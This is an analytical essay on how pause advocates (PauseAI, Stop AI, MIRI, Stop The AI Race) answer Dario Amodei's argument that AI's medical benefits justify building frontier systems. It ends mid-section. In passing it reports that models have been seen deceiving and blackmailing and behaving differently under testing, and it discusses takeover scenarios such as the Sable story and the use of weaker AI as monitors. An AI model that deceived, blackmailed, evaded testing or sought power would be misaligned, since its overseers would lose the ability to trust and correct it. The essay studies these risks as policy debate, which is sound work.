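# How pause advocates answer AI laboratories' argument from benefits

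## The laboratories, the pause movement and what they dispute

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build some of the world's most capable AI systems, and in 2023 their chief executives acknowledged that AI could cause human extinction. One of the companies' main reasons for continuing is the good that advanced AI could do, above all in medicine. Since 2023, a protest movement has emerged that rejects this reasoning and wants the work to stop.

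In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, sat down with a chalkboard outside Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, and began a 30-day fast. He called on the company's managers and staff to "immediately stop their reckless actions" (Morgan, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that AI could deliver decades of medical progress in a few years. The two sides dispute whether the prospect of cures can justify the danger of developing AI.

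### The systems and the danger

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of training their successors. Narrow AI, also known as tool AI, does one kind of task, such as predicting protein structures. OpenAI says it is working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

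People disagree about how close the companies have come to AGI. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, with large gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes OpenAI's leaders and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, talking openly about the arrival of AGI. Earlier that summer, according to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, contained an intrusion that OpenAI later connected to its own internal testing.

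Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or humanity intend. Training, rather than line-by-line programming, shapes a modern model's behaviour, and nobody can yet reliably predict what the model will aim at in a new situation. A superintelligence with an aim even slightly different from the intended one could be dangerous, because almost any aim is easier to reach with more resources and without people who might switch the system off. A system that far outmatches humans could probably acquire those resources and remove those people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard illustration is a machine that is instructed to make as many paperclips as possible and removes the people who stand in its way. The catastrophe at issue is human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of human control over the future.

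Experts differ widely on how likely this is. PauseAI's *FAQ* gives a range of 2 to 97 percent among AI safety researchers, with an average of 30, and a mean of about 14 percent and a median of 5 among AI researchers in general. PauseAI US, a sister group, cites "a 1 in 6 chance" of extinction in its profile on Idealist, a site for non-profit organisations. That figure is close to the mean for AI researchers in general but well above the median. Half of those researchers put the risk at 5 percent or lower, and a minority with high estimates raises the mean. PauseAI warns that people who fear AI are more likely to go into safety research, and that people who expect good from it are more likely to go into AI. Still, 5 percent is a very large risk when the outcome is everyone's death, so even a company that accepts the low estimate owes an explanation.

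### Who asks for what

Anthropic is the clearest example of a safety-focused laboratory, meaning a company that builds frontier AI while naming catastrophic risk as a central concern. OpenAI and Google DeepMind partly fit this description. Their critics are smaller groups with less money, and they are less united than their shared vocabulary suggests.

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. He put his job on hold to do it, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, and the group's first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, traces the name to a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that is now the group's largest single funder. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes report that the group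 spent under $600,000 in three years, across more than 15 countries, and that its largest protest drew 300 people.

PauseAI wants governments to agree on a binding treaty that halts the training of more capable general-purpose models. It campaigns only through lawful protest and lobbying. A member of the European Parliament told the group that she agreed with it but could not act without public support. PauseAI argues that expert briefings persuade politicians, but only visible support from voters makes it safe for them to act. Its marches are meant to show how many voters support a pause. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, and da Rui, who also writes for the group, call the pause an instrument and say they would support a better one if one emerged. In September 2026 Fournes was urging supporters to press for a pause treaty between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

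PauseAI US is a separate legal entity from PauseAI, as its founder, Holly Elmore, stresses in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*. Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, runs the group from the San Francisco Bay Area, and it campaigns through petitions, public events and grassroots lobbying. Her stated aim, in the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore*, is an international treaty that pauses frontier development until representative oversight is in place and the work can continue safely. PauseAI's policy position is nearly the same, but the two groups have fallen out over conduct. In 2026 PauseAI withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership. In its notice, *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, it objected to attacks on people's character, as opposed to their actions. Several commenters who share the group's fears found that distinction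 untenable.

Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner founded Stop AI in 2024 after falling out with PauseAI, where both had been active, over their wish to break the law in non-violent ways. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Stop AI's main tactic is the blockade. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (an organiser's post of 2024) announced a sit-in at the company's gate that October, and Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* records three arrests the following February, after members had blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. In its written proposal, the group bases its hopes on research into civil resistance, which it takes to show that movements usually win once 3.5 percent of a population takes part. That research concerned the overthrow of governments, and Stop AI gives little argument for applying the figure to AI policy.

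Neither founder still belongs to Stop AI. The group says it removed both in 2025, while Morgan writes that Reichstadter left that August amid internal disputes. Either way, he did not represent Stop AI when he fasted outside Anthropic. Stop AI's current leaders say they are committed to non-violence. After someone tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member.

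The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research non-profit in Berkeley where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, appeared in 2025. MIRI wants an international halt and works mainly through research and policy proposals. On the book's website, *March to Stop Superintelligence* advertises a march in Washington, calls for a treaty against building superintelligence, and predicts that if anyone builds it with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die.

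Stop The AI Race (2026) made a smaller demand, that each laboratory's chief executive publicly promise to pause frontier development if every other laboratory did the same. In a second version of the call, Stop The AI Race adds independent auditors to check compliance. The group's organiser, Michaël Trazzi, is a filmmaker and former AI researcher who had held his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. On 21 March 2026 the group marched in San Francisco from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to Elon Musk's company xAI. By September it had turned to the city government, and Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, announced a march to ask San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause within the city.

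### Pause, conditional pause and ban

News coverage tends to run these demands together, although they place the duty to act on different people and would end under different conditions.

| Demand | Who must act | When it begins | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause (PauseAI) | Governments, by treaty | On agreement, though single countries may start earlier | When developers can build such systems safely and under democratic control |
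| Conditional pause (Stop the AI Race, March 2026) | The laboratories' chief executives | When every other major laboratory also stops | The call names no end |
| Ban on superintelligence (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Governments, by treaty | On agreement | No date; the argument rests on current techniques and understanding |
| Permanent ban on AGI (Stop AI) | Governments, under pressure from mass protest | As soon as possible, in the United States first | Never |

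A conditional pause requires nothing of a company until its rivals have agreed. Laboratory leaders can therefore endorse it more easily than unilateral restraint, in which one laboratory stops or slows while the others continue. Reichstadter demanded unilateral restraint from Anthropic.

A pause and a ban differ less than their names suggest. PauseAI (2024) would forbid training general models more powerful than GPT-4 unless developers can guarantee their safety, and it adds that alignment may prove unsolvable, in which case the halt should be permanent. Stop AI believes no experiment could show that an AGI will stay safe forever, so it argues that nobody should build one. The groups differ here over whether anyone could ever meet the safety condition. This matters for the argument from benefits because a temporary pause only delays the benefits frontier AI could bring, while a permanent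 ban gives up any that narrow AI cannot provide.

PauseAI's 2024 text counts a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if it has over a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, or if developers expect it to exceed GPT-4's abilities. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the text, taken literally, would now forbid companies to train anything as good as the models they already sell, which is stricter than the word "pause" suggests.

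Stop AI would go much further and destroy existing general-purpose models. It also proposes an eventual ceiling of 10^12 operations for training any neural network, which it says would leave room for some specialised tools. That looks like a mistake. The proposal compares the ceiling with IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and gives Watson's speed as 80 trillion operations a second. A machine that fast would reach the ceiling in an eightieth of a second. Hardly any useful neural networks, including medical ones, could be trained under that limit.

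### The argument from benefits

The laboratories rarely set out their reasoning as a formal argument, but the benefit-based justification for building frontier AI comes down to three premises:

1. The benefits of advanced AI are vast.
2. Those benefits need frontier AI; narrow tools would not deliver them.
3. The risk is worth taking, or else someone will run it whatever a careful laboratory does.

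If all three premises hold, a laboratory that cares about safety seems right to build AI. But the last premise contains two separate claims, and a company can rely on either. One is that the gamble is a good one, which requires no claim about competitors. The other is that the danger will come anyway and that a careful developer at the front reduces it a little. An executive who accepts the second claim may still take part while thinking the gamble is bad, so showing that the odds are terrible does not refute that executive.

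Few of the critics dispute that the benefits are vast. PauseAI, which describes most of its members as techno-optimists, mainly disputes the need for frontier AI. It argues for stopping the largest general systems and keeping the narrow ones that already help doctors and scientists. Yudkowsky and Soares dispute that the risk is worth taking, because a catastrophe would destroy both the cures and the patients. Stop AI also rejects the risk, arguing that no promise of curing cancer can justify building a system that nobody can show to be safe. Another objection to taking the risk is that, even if the odds are good, a few companies may not be entitled to gamble on everyone else's behalf without their consent.

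Pause advocates have a different answer to the claim that someone will run the risk anyway. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that leading AI developers increasingly agreed that a slowdown may soon be necessary and that no single laboratory can risk slowing down alone. By then, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to back an international framework that could slow development. Da Rui and Fournes accept much of this. They agree that pausing unilaterally is "no long-term answer", and they distinguish leaders who stay in the race for fear of something worse from those who are simply prepared to gamble everyone's lives. Their treaty, like Trazzi's conditional promise, is meant to make the claim false by getting rivals to stop as well. Reichstadter's fast implied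 a more demanding position, that Anthropic should stop whatever the others do.

The weakest point of the argument as it stands is that none of its three premises concerns timing. If frontier AI could find a cure in 2030, it could still find it in 2050. To show that vast benefits justify building now, the laboratories need to add either that waiting would do too much harm or that it would improve safety too little. The strongest evidence of harm is the people who would die in the meantime of diseases that frontier AI could have cured. How much a pause would improve safety depends on whether alignment research can advance while frontier training is stopped, and on whether the pause would hold.

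## The laboratories' case that the benefits justify building

The companies' case for building combines three claims: the benefits of advanced AI would be enormous, people die while they wait for those benefits, and a careful company is more likely than a careless one to deliver them safely. Each claim needs its own evidence, and someone can accept one while rejecting the others. Dario Amodei has defended all three in essays and interviews, in far more detail than OpenAI and Google DeepMind have given in their short statements.

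### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) describes the world that AI could bring about if everything went right. Its predictions cover the five to ten years after the arrival of what he calls powerful AI, a term he prefers to AGI. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and can direct laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working ten to a hundred times faster than a person. He calls these copies a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and in 2024 he thought powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026.

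Amodei's central prediction is that such a system would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Many biologists doubt that AI can do so much, because better analysis cannot make up for poor data. Amodei replies that he has in mind a virtual biologist that would design experiments, tell people or robots to run them, and invent new methods of measurement, so his case depends on frontier AI. He cites AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts protein structures and won its creators a Nobel Prize, as evidence that AI can outdo decades of human effort. But AlphaFold is narrow AI, as he acknowledges, so its success supports his critics' case at least as much as his own.

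Amodei bases the figure of 50 to 100 years on a tenfold increase in the rate of important discoveries. He estimates that biology produces about one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that these account for more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks more talent would produce more of them, because the same few researchers often make several, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many also came late. Scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Other discoveries began as small projects that few people believed in, so money does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Because most major discoveries do not depend on one another, millions of AI researchers could pursue many at once.

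Hindsight makes this evidence look stronger than it is. CRISPR seems like an obvious missed opportunity because it worked. Hundreds of other ideas may have looked just as promising and led nowhere, and researchers could have distinguished them from CRISPR only by running experiments. If so, slow experiments hold biology back more than a shortage of talent does. Amodei himself calls the tenfold increase a guess.

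He also admits several limits. Cell cultures can take weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and studies of people can take decades. Some data do not exist yet, and some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. Laws and people's habits slow progress further. He is therefore very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, although he expects it to find ways round many of these obstacles over time.

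Clinical trials look like the hardest obstacle to Amodei's schedule. He argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any effect. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and he expects very effective drugs to take about a year from start to finish. But the vaccines were an unusually favourable case, because the virus was spreading so fast that researchers could compare infection rates within months. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease may have to run for years before researchers know who falls ill, however well the drug works. Amodei sees the same difficulty with drugs against ageing. Much of his schedule depends on his hope that AI will help to find biological markers, or build laboratory models, that reveal the result sooner.

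If the schedule holds, he expects doctors to be able to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, prevent Alzheimer's and cure most mental illness. He expects the human lifespan to double to about 150 years, and thinks cancer deaths and new cases could fall by 95 percent or more. He concedes that he used no rigorous method to make the list and that it will almost certainly be wrong in its details.

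The cancer figure goes well beyond the trend he cites for it, a decades-long fall in death rates of about 2 percent a year. At that rate, 50 years of progress would cut them by 64 percent and 100 years by 87 percent. A 95 percent cut would take almost 150 years, so even compressing a full century of progress would fall short. The lifespan estimate is shakier. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century mostly because fewer children died, which tells us little about whether medicine can slow ageing. Still, a 64 percent cut in cancer deaths would be one of the great achievements of medicine, so the benefits could be enormous even if many details are wrong.

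Amodei is less confident about the benefits outside medicine. Income per head is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. He worries that corruption and weak institutions could keep the gains from the people who most need them. He also sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy or peace, since it could also give autocrats better propaganda and surveillance.

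Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, have made similar promises with less detail. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that criticises the technology industry, played clips of both men on its podcast. Altman said that OpenAI was building tools that could one day help with challenges "like climate change and curing cancer". Hassabis said that "one day maybe we can cure all disease" with AI's help. Neither remark includes a date or a rate of progress, and without those nobody can work out how much benefit people would lose through a delay.

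### The people who die waiting

Amodei's reason for hurrying is partly personal. His father, Riccardo, died in 2006 after a long struggle with a rare illness, and Amodei, then a graduate student at Princeton, switched from theoretical physics to biology. He told this story to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in an interview released in July 2025, and said that the cure rate for the disease rose from 50 percent to roughly 95 percent within three or four years of his father's death (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025).

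He brought this up in response to people who call him a "doomer" and accuse him of wanting to slow AI down. Kantrowitz's profile of him for Big Technology (2025) quotes him as saying "my father died because of cures that could have happened a few years [earlier]". The transcript has "later", an apparent slip that Kantrowitz corrected.

Of every hundred people who had the disease when his father did, about 45 died who would have lived had they fallen ill a few years later. Tristan Harris, who presents the Center for Humane Technology's case, says that cancer kills almost 10 million people a year. By the same reasoning, if AI could cut those deaths by 95 percent and the treatments reached everyone, each year of delay would mean about nine million avoidable deaths from cancer alone. Nick Bostrom has since built a model that weighs such deaths against the risk of catastrophe.

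A number like that is only as reliable as the forecast behind it. Finding a cure for Riccardo Amodei's disease a few years sooner would also have put nobody else in danger, whereas frontier AI could, as his son agrees, threaten humanity as a whole. The deaths during a delay matter, but they justify building quickly only if doing so does not put more lives at risk than it saves. Not everyone who has lost a relative to disease is persuaded by the laboratories' argument. Harris, whose mother died of cancer in 2018, remains sceptical that superintelligence will cure it.

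Amodei told Kantrowitz that he warns about the risks "so that we don't have to slow down". On this view, if safety research keeps up with the technology, patients can have the cures both soon and safely. But he added that he would want to slow down a lot if models became a few years more advanced while the techniques for controlling them stayed where they were in 2025. He therefore accepts that safety can be worth the deaths a delay would cause, and he disagrees with pause advocates partly about whether the danger is already great enough to justify a delay.

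### The dangers, and why he would not stop

Amodei left the dangers for a second long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. He asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. They might have hostile aims of their own. Terrorists might use them to kill on a huge scale, or a dictator to seize power. Even if they were peaceful, they could put a large part of the workforce out of a job. Amodei thought a competent official might call this the most serious national security threat in a century. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

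Fortune reported that when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, the risk factors it listed for investors included the end of humanity.

Amodei nonetheless thought the odds of overcoming the dangers were good if people act decisively and carefully. He rejected the argument that training will inevitably make a powerful AI seek power for itself. In his view, models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from, rather than pursuing one fixed goal as the argument's proponents assume. He also said that people who do not build AI every day underestimate how often neat theories about it turn out wrong. But he called misalignment a real risk and said researchers had already seen models deceive and blackmail.

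The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objected that this is largely an appeal to authority. He wrote that if experience in the laboratory gives Amodei grounds to expect a good outcome, Amodei should explain the reasoning to everyone else. The objection is fair. Amodei does offer one substantive reason, the systems' humanlike motives, but humans have often sought power. And if theory predicts these systems' behavior poorly, optimists cannot rely on it either.

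After describing these dangers, Amodei still called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, that other companies would build it nearly as fast if one held back, and that authoritarian countries would continue even if all the democracies stopped. This argument doesn't depend on AI producing cures, and it would no longer apply if governments could enforce a worldwide halt. He would then have to defend building AI by pointing to its benefits and the harm of delay.

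Amodei did allow for what he called a "slight moderation" of the pace. Democracies could gain a lead of a few years by denying chips and chipmaking equipment to authoritarian states, then use some of that lead to build more carefully. Patients would wait longer under this plan too, though not as long as under a long pause. Amodei accepts that delay when he thinks the extra time can be used well.

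### A careful company at the front

The remaining claim concerns who builds the technology. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out the character and values it wants the model to have, Anthropic describes its strategy as a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, careful developers should be at the front. Anthropic gave a related reason in its 2023 "Core Views on AI Safety", that some safety research requires access to the most capable models.

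Amodei told Kantrowitz that one careful company might improve the others through what he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic was the first to publish a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules that ties the training and release of a model to the dangers it poses. According to Amodei, people inside rival companies who wanted similar rules could then point to Anthropic's when they argued with their managers. He said that commercial strength helps, because rivals pay attention to a company they have to compete with.

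He gave another example at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Anthropic funded research into mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model, for about four years before it had any commercial value, and published all of it for others to use. That is good evidence that the company will spend money on safety when it does not have to. It is weaker evidence of whether the company would give up its place among the leading laboratories if safety required it, because funding the research did not involve that sacrifice.

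The strategy could also matter because governments are slow. Amodei wrote in a later post that Congress can take several years to act, and that meanwhile AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the full country of geniuses. Until Congress acted, much would depend on how the developers behaved.

Amodei's own career shows a drawback of the strategy. Before he founded Anthropic, he helped lead work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. He told Kantrowitz that the original purpose was safety research. He and his colleagues had invented a way to train models on people's judgements of their answers, but it did not work on small models, so they built larger ones. GPT-3 then became the basis for ChatGPT, which set off much of the competition that now makes it hard for any company to slow down. Amodei concludes that safety and capability are too closely connected for anyone to work on one alone. If he is right,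 a careful company that works on the most advanced models will also tend to make AI more capable.

He dislikes the suggestion that building AI amounts to rolling the dice. He told Kantrowitz that it is a "multi-step game", in which a developer trains a somewhat more powerful model, tests it harder than the last and then decides what to do next. This has an advantage over a single throw, because the developer can respond to a bad result. But it works only if testing reveals the danger in time, and he warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* that testing might not, since models are known to behave differently in different circumstances.

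The cures are also hard to use as a defense of Anthropic in particular. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei explained that he usually talks about risks because market forces will bring most of AI's benefits anyway, unless a disaster prevents it, while the risks depend much more on what people do. If that is right, Anthropic's work adds little to the chance that someone will use AI to cure cancer. It might improve the chance that people survive to receive the cure, so the case for Anthropic depends mainly on whether having it among the leading developers makes a catastrophe less likely.

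## Yudkowsky and Soares: racing destroys the benefits it promises

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree with Amodei that AI smarter than people could do enormous good. They want humanity to build it one day and would consider it a great tragedy if that never happened. Yudkowsky spent several years trying to bring such AI about as fast as possible, before he concluded that making an AI intelligent would not automatically make it aligned.

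Yudkowsky and Soares answer the argument from benefits on a page called *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* in the online supplement to their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that people who rush to collect the benefits will get none of them, because the superintelligence they build will kill everyone.

### The same people die

Yudkowsky and Soares think the choice is between rushing, which kills everyone, and taking enough time to do the job properly. The case for hurrying often sounds like a choice between taking the gamble now and never having the cures, which they call a false dichotomy.

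Yudkowsky and Soares take seriously the objection that a cure that arrives decades later is no use to someone who dies in the meantime. They accept that a superintelligence could defeat cancer, heart disease and ageing far sooner than human researchers could. Delay would therefore mean more deaths, they write, except that "superintelligence kills exactly the same people". A patient with two years to live gains nothing from a machine that kills her and her doctors after one year. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, the deaths during a delay are no reason to hurry, because hurrying would not prevent them.

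Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that sick people have a better chance of survival if the world stops racing to build general AI. Researchers could continue working on gene therapy and cancer vaccines, with narrow AI to help them. For patients who would die before those treatments arrived, they recommend brain preservation, which means storing a person's brain after the heart has stopped, in the hope that later medicine can revive the person.

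Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to offer immortality could almost surely restore someone from a properly preserved brain. This argument is better than it may sound, because anyone who expects a superintelligence to defeat ageing already expects it to do things far beyond present medicine, and so cannot easily dismiss revival as too difficult.

The bigger doubt is whether brain preservation would work. Nobody has revived a preserved human brain, and nobody knows whether current methods keep the fine structure that holds a person's memories and character. If they destroy it, even a superintelligence may be unable to restore the person. Yudkowsky and Soares offer no evidence on this. Preservation would also have to reach the people who need it, including those who die suddenly or in poor countries, and someone would have to maintain the stored brains for decades. At present, it is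 an option for very few of the people who would die during a delay.

Yudkowsky and Soares also object that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in severe danger for a chance at a cure, or asked the families. They are harshest about people who would risk everyone's life for a small chance at their own immortality, and call this "mustache-twirling villainy". They advise these people, too, to sign up for brain preservation.

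### A halt of decades

How much people would give up in a halt depends on how long it lasts. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the halt they propose to last decades, though not forever. They want the leading countries to sign a treaty that would put most high-performance AI chips under monitoring and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence, including research into cheaper ways of training powerful models. Member states would enforce the treaty against countries that refused to comply, bombing their data centres as a last resort.

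Yudkowsky and Soares are vaguer about what should end the halt. They warn against superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and understanding, so presumably both would have to improve a great deal. They tentatively suggest that scientists find ways to enhance human intelligence and that the enhanced people then work on alignment. If this meant selecting or editing embryos, the children would need about 20 years to grow up before they could start.

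About 60 million people die each year, so roughly 1.8 billion would die during a 30-year halt. Even a superintelligence could not have saved all of them, and ordinary medical progress during the halt would save some people who would die today. But the number is large enough that Yudkowsky and Soares can't justify a halt just by saying that the benefits can wait. They also need continued development to be worse, and they think it is, because they regard death from a superintelligence built with current methods as close to certain.

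### Why they are so sure

Yudkowsky and Soares spend most of the book arguing for that near-certainty. They think a machine trained to succeed will also come to want things, in the sense that a chess program acts as if it wants to win. Those wants may have little to do with what its developers intended. The book compares this to evolution, which favoured humans who survived and had children, yet humans ended up craving ice cream.

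Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence with strange aims would have little reason to keep people around, and they do not think people could defeat it. They compare the fight to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. They also think developers could not learn from the disaster and try again. MIRI's statement *The Problem* calls human extinction the "default outcome" unless governments halt development, and Yudkowsky once told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI.

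That last figure comes from *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus's (2025) review of the book in Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Kraus takes the danger seriously but thinks such confidence is premature, because nobody knows how hard alignment will be, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, or how the world will change before anyone builds a superintelligence.

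On alignment, Kraus points out that evolution had no engineers who could stop it, test the results and change course. He also thinks AI systems might speed up alignment research before they become dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would be too clever to trust, and that humans cannot tell good solutions from bad ones. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a system capable enough to help and safe enough to use.

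He is also unconvinced by the book's story of a takeover by an AI named Sable. In it, the company that builds Sable does no real safety testing, governments have no meaningful rules, and intelligence agencies blame human hackers for Sable's attacks. People could make a takeover much harder by tightening security at companies and biology laboratories, or by using simpler AI systems to monitor the powerful ones.

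Amodei's "multi-step game" depends on testing, so the disagreement about testing matters most for him. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers can learn little about an AI that could kill everyone by testing one too weak to do so, just as tests on Earth cannot show that a spacecraft will survive near Mars. Kraus objects that they never make clear why the division between the two kinds of AI should be so sharp. If systems improve gradually, lessons from one generation may carry over to the next.

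These objections make a figure of 99.5 percent look far too high. Someone who gave Yudkowsky and Soares an 80 percent chance of being right on each of Kraus's three questions would put the overall risk at about 51 percent. Yudkowsky has long warned against this kind of multiplication, which he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy", and he has a point, because the questions are connected. If alignment proves harder than expected, for example, the AI systems meant to monitor the dangerous one may be unreliable too. Such connections can raise the estimate, but with an 80 percent chance on each question, it cannot exceed 80 percent.

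Many people who work on AI safety accept that a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone but put the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent or lower. They are still uncomfortable with the companies' plans. Kraus concludes that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high.

### MIRI's quarrel with Amodei

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warned against "doomerism". He meant both the belief that doom is inevitable, which he called false and self-fulfilling, and more generally a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI risk. He did not say whom he had in mind, but several people at MIRI thought he meant them and had described them badly.

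Harlan Stewart replied in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*. Stewart works on MIRI's communications but was speaking for himself. He said that if he thought doom was inevitable he would relax, since there would be no point in working to prevent it. He put the risk from a superintelligence built with current methods at over 90 percent, but his overall estimate was 60 to 90 percent, mostly because people might decide not to build one. The important question for him was whether the risk is high enough to justify a pause.

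Stewart is right that MIRI does not think humanity is doomed whatever it does, but Amodei's criticism does not depend entirely on that mistake. He also wrote that he does not consider misalignment "even probable, from first principles", which contradicts MIRI's view. The book does say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with current techniques, which is very close to calling doom inevitable once someone builds it.

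MIRI also complained about Amodei's claim that the pessimists assume an AI "monomaniacally focused" on one narrow goal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected several of the replies in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Rob Bensinger of MIRI pointed out that a whole book now explained the pessimists' real position. Yudkowsky wrote that the number of goals makes no difference. He and others use an AI that wants only paperclips as a simple example, but one that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would be just as dangerous if human survival was not among them.

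This is a good answer to the point about a single goal, but it doesn't address the rest of Amodei's objection, that models with humanlike motives may not pursue any set of goals so relentlessly. Stewart replied that companies want AI that can run a business or make discoveries, and that a system that is bad at pursuing goals would be bad at those jobs. That seems plausible, although many people are very good at their jobs without trying to seize power.

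Stewart also accused Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that it should always act as if alignment might be extremely hard unless it had enough evidence to the contrary. In 2026, Amodei wrote that "much more significant action" would depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. The contrast is weaker than Stewart suggests, because the 2023 passage was about how Anthropic itself should behave and the 2026 passage was mainly about what governments should impose. Still, if the danger could appear suddenly, as Anthropic warned in 2023, governments that wait for clear evidence may get it too late.

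Finally, Stewart rejected Amodei's view that stopping AI is "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if influential people keep saying countries cannot cooperate, countries will be less likely to try. He also thought Amodei had overlooked how hard it is to make advanced chips. A treaty could control those chips, and MIRI's technical governance team has drafted one that Stewart wanted Amodei to discuss in detail. Amodei's own plan to slow authoritarian states relies on denying them chips, so he already accepts that governments can control who builds powerful AI by controlling chips. He doubts that rival governments would agree to accept such controls on themselves. Stewart was not optimistic about that either, but he thought it was worth trying.

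### At a risk of ten percent

Yudkowsky and Soares direct their argument about benefits at people who accept that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone and want to build it anyway. They call that position madness and compare it to jumping off a cliff because the altitude is uncomfortable. They acknowledge that someone who does not believe in the danger is making a different argument. Amodei is somewhere in between. He thinks the danger is real but the odds are good, so he can accept their argument and deny that it applies to him.

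Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent and AI otherwise cures people in time. Then it is no longer true that the same people die. A dying patient would have a 90 percent chance of being saved if the companies went ahead, and brain preservation would have to work nine times out of ten to give her the same odds. If the chance of catastrophe is 99.5 percent, Yudkowsky's figure, preservation would only have to work one time in 200.

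For humanity as a whole, the gamble still looks terrible at 10 percent. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so a 10 percent chance of killing all of them amounts to 830 million deaths on average. If a safe superintelligence would immediately end all 60 million deaths a year, and waiting would remove the danger completely, a halt of less than about 14 years would prevent more deaths than it allowed. The first assumption is generous to the laboratories and the second to pause advocates. The limit would be about 130 years at a risk of 95 percent, and about seven years at 5 percent, the median estimate among AI researchers.

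So a 10 percent risk can justify a halt of several years but, on these assumptions, not the decades that Yudkowsky and Soares want. The justifiable halt would be longer if AI prevented only some deaths, or took years to do so, as even Amodei expects. It would be shorter if waiting reduced the risk only a little. The calculation also gives a child's death the same weight as a 90-year-old's and leaves out people not yet born. Including them could justify a much longer halt.

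The false-choice argument holds at any level of risk, as long as waiting makes AI safer and development can resume afterwards. The complaint that nobody asked the families becomes more important as the risk falls. If superintelligence were almost certain to kill everyone, the patient and her family would have the same reason to refuse. If the risk were 10 percent, she might reasonably want the companies to go ahead, and her healthy daughter might reasonably disagree.

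## PauseAI and its allies: stop the frontier, keep the useful tools

PauseAI thinks the dying patient and her healthy daughter could both have much of what they want. If governments stopped only the training of more capable general models, doctors and scientists could keep using existing AI and build more narrow tools. People can accept this without sharing the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares, as long as they believe that frontier AI is fairly dangerous and that narrower tools could do most of the same good. Whether narrower tools could do that much good depends partly on which systems count as tools.

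### What PauseAI would stop

PauseAI wants to ban only the development of the largest general-purpose AI systems. It says almost all existing AI and most future models would stay legal. It gives image recognition for diagnosing cancer as an example of narrow AI that the ban would not affect.

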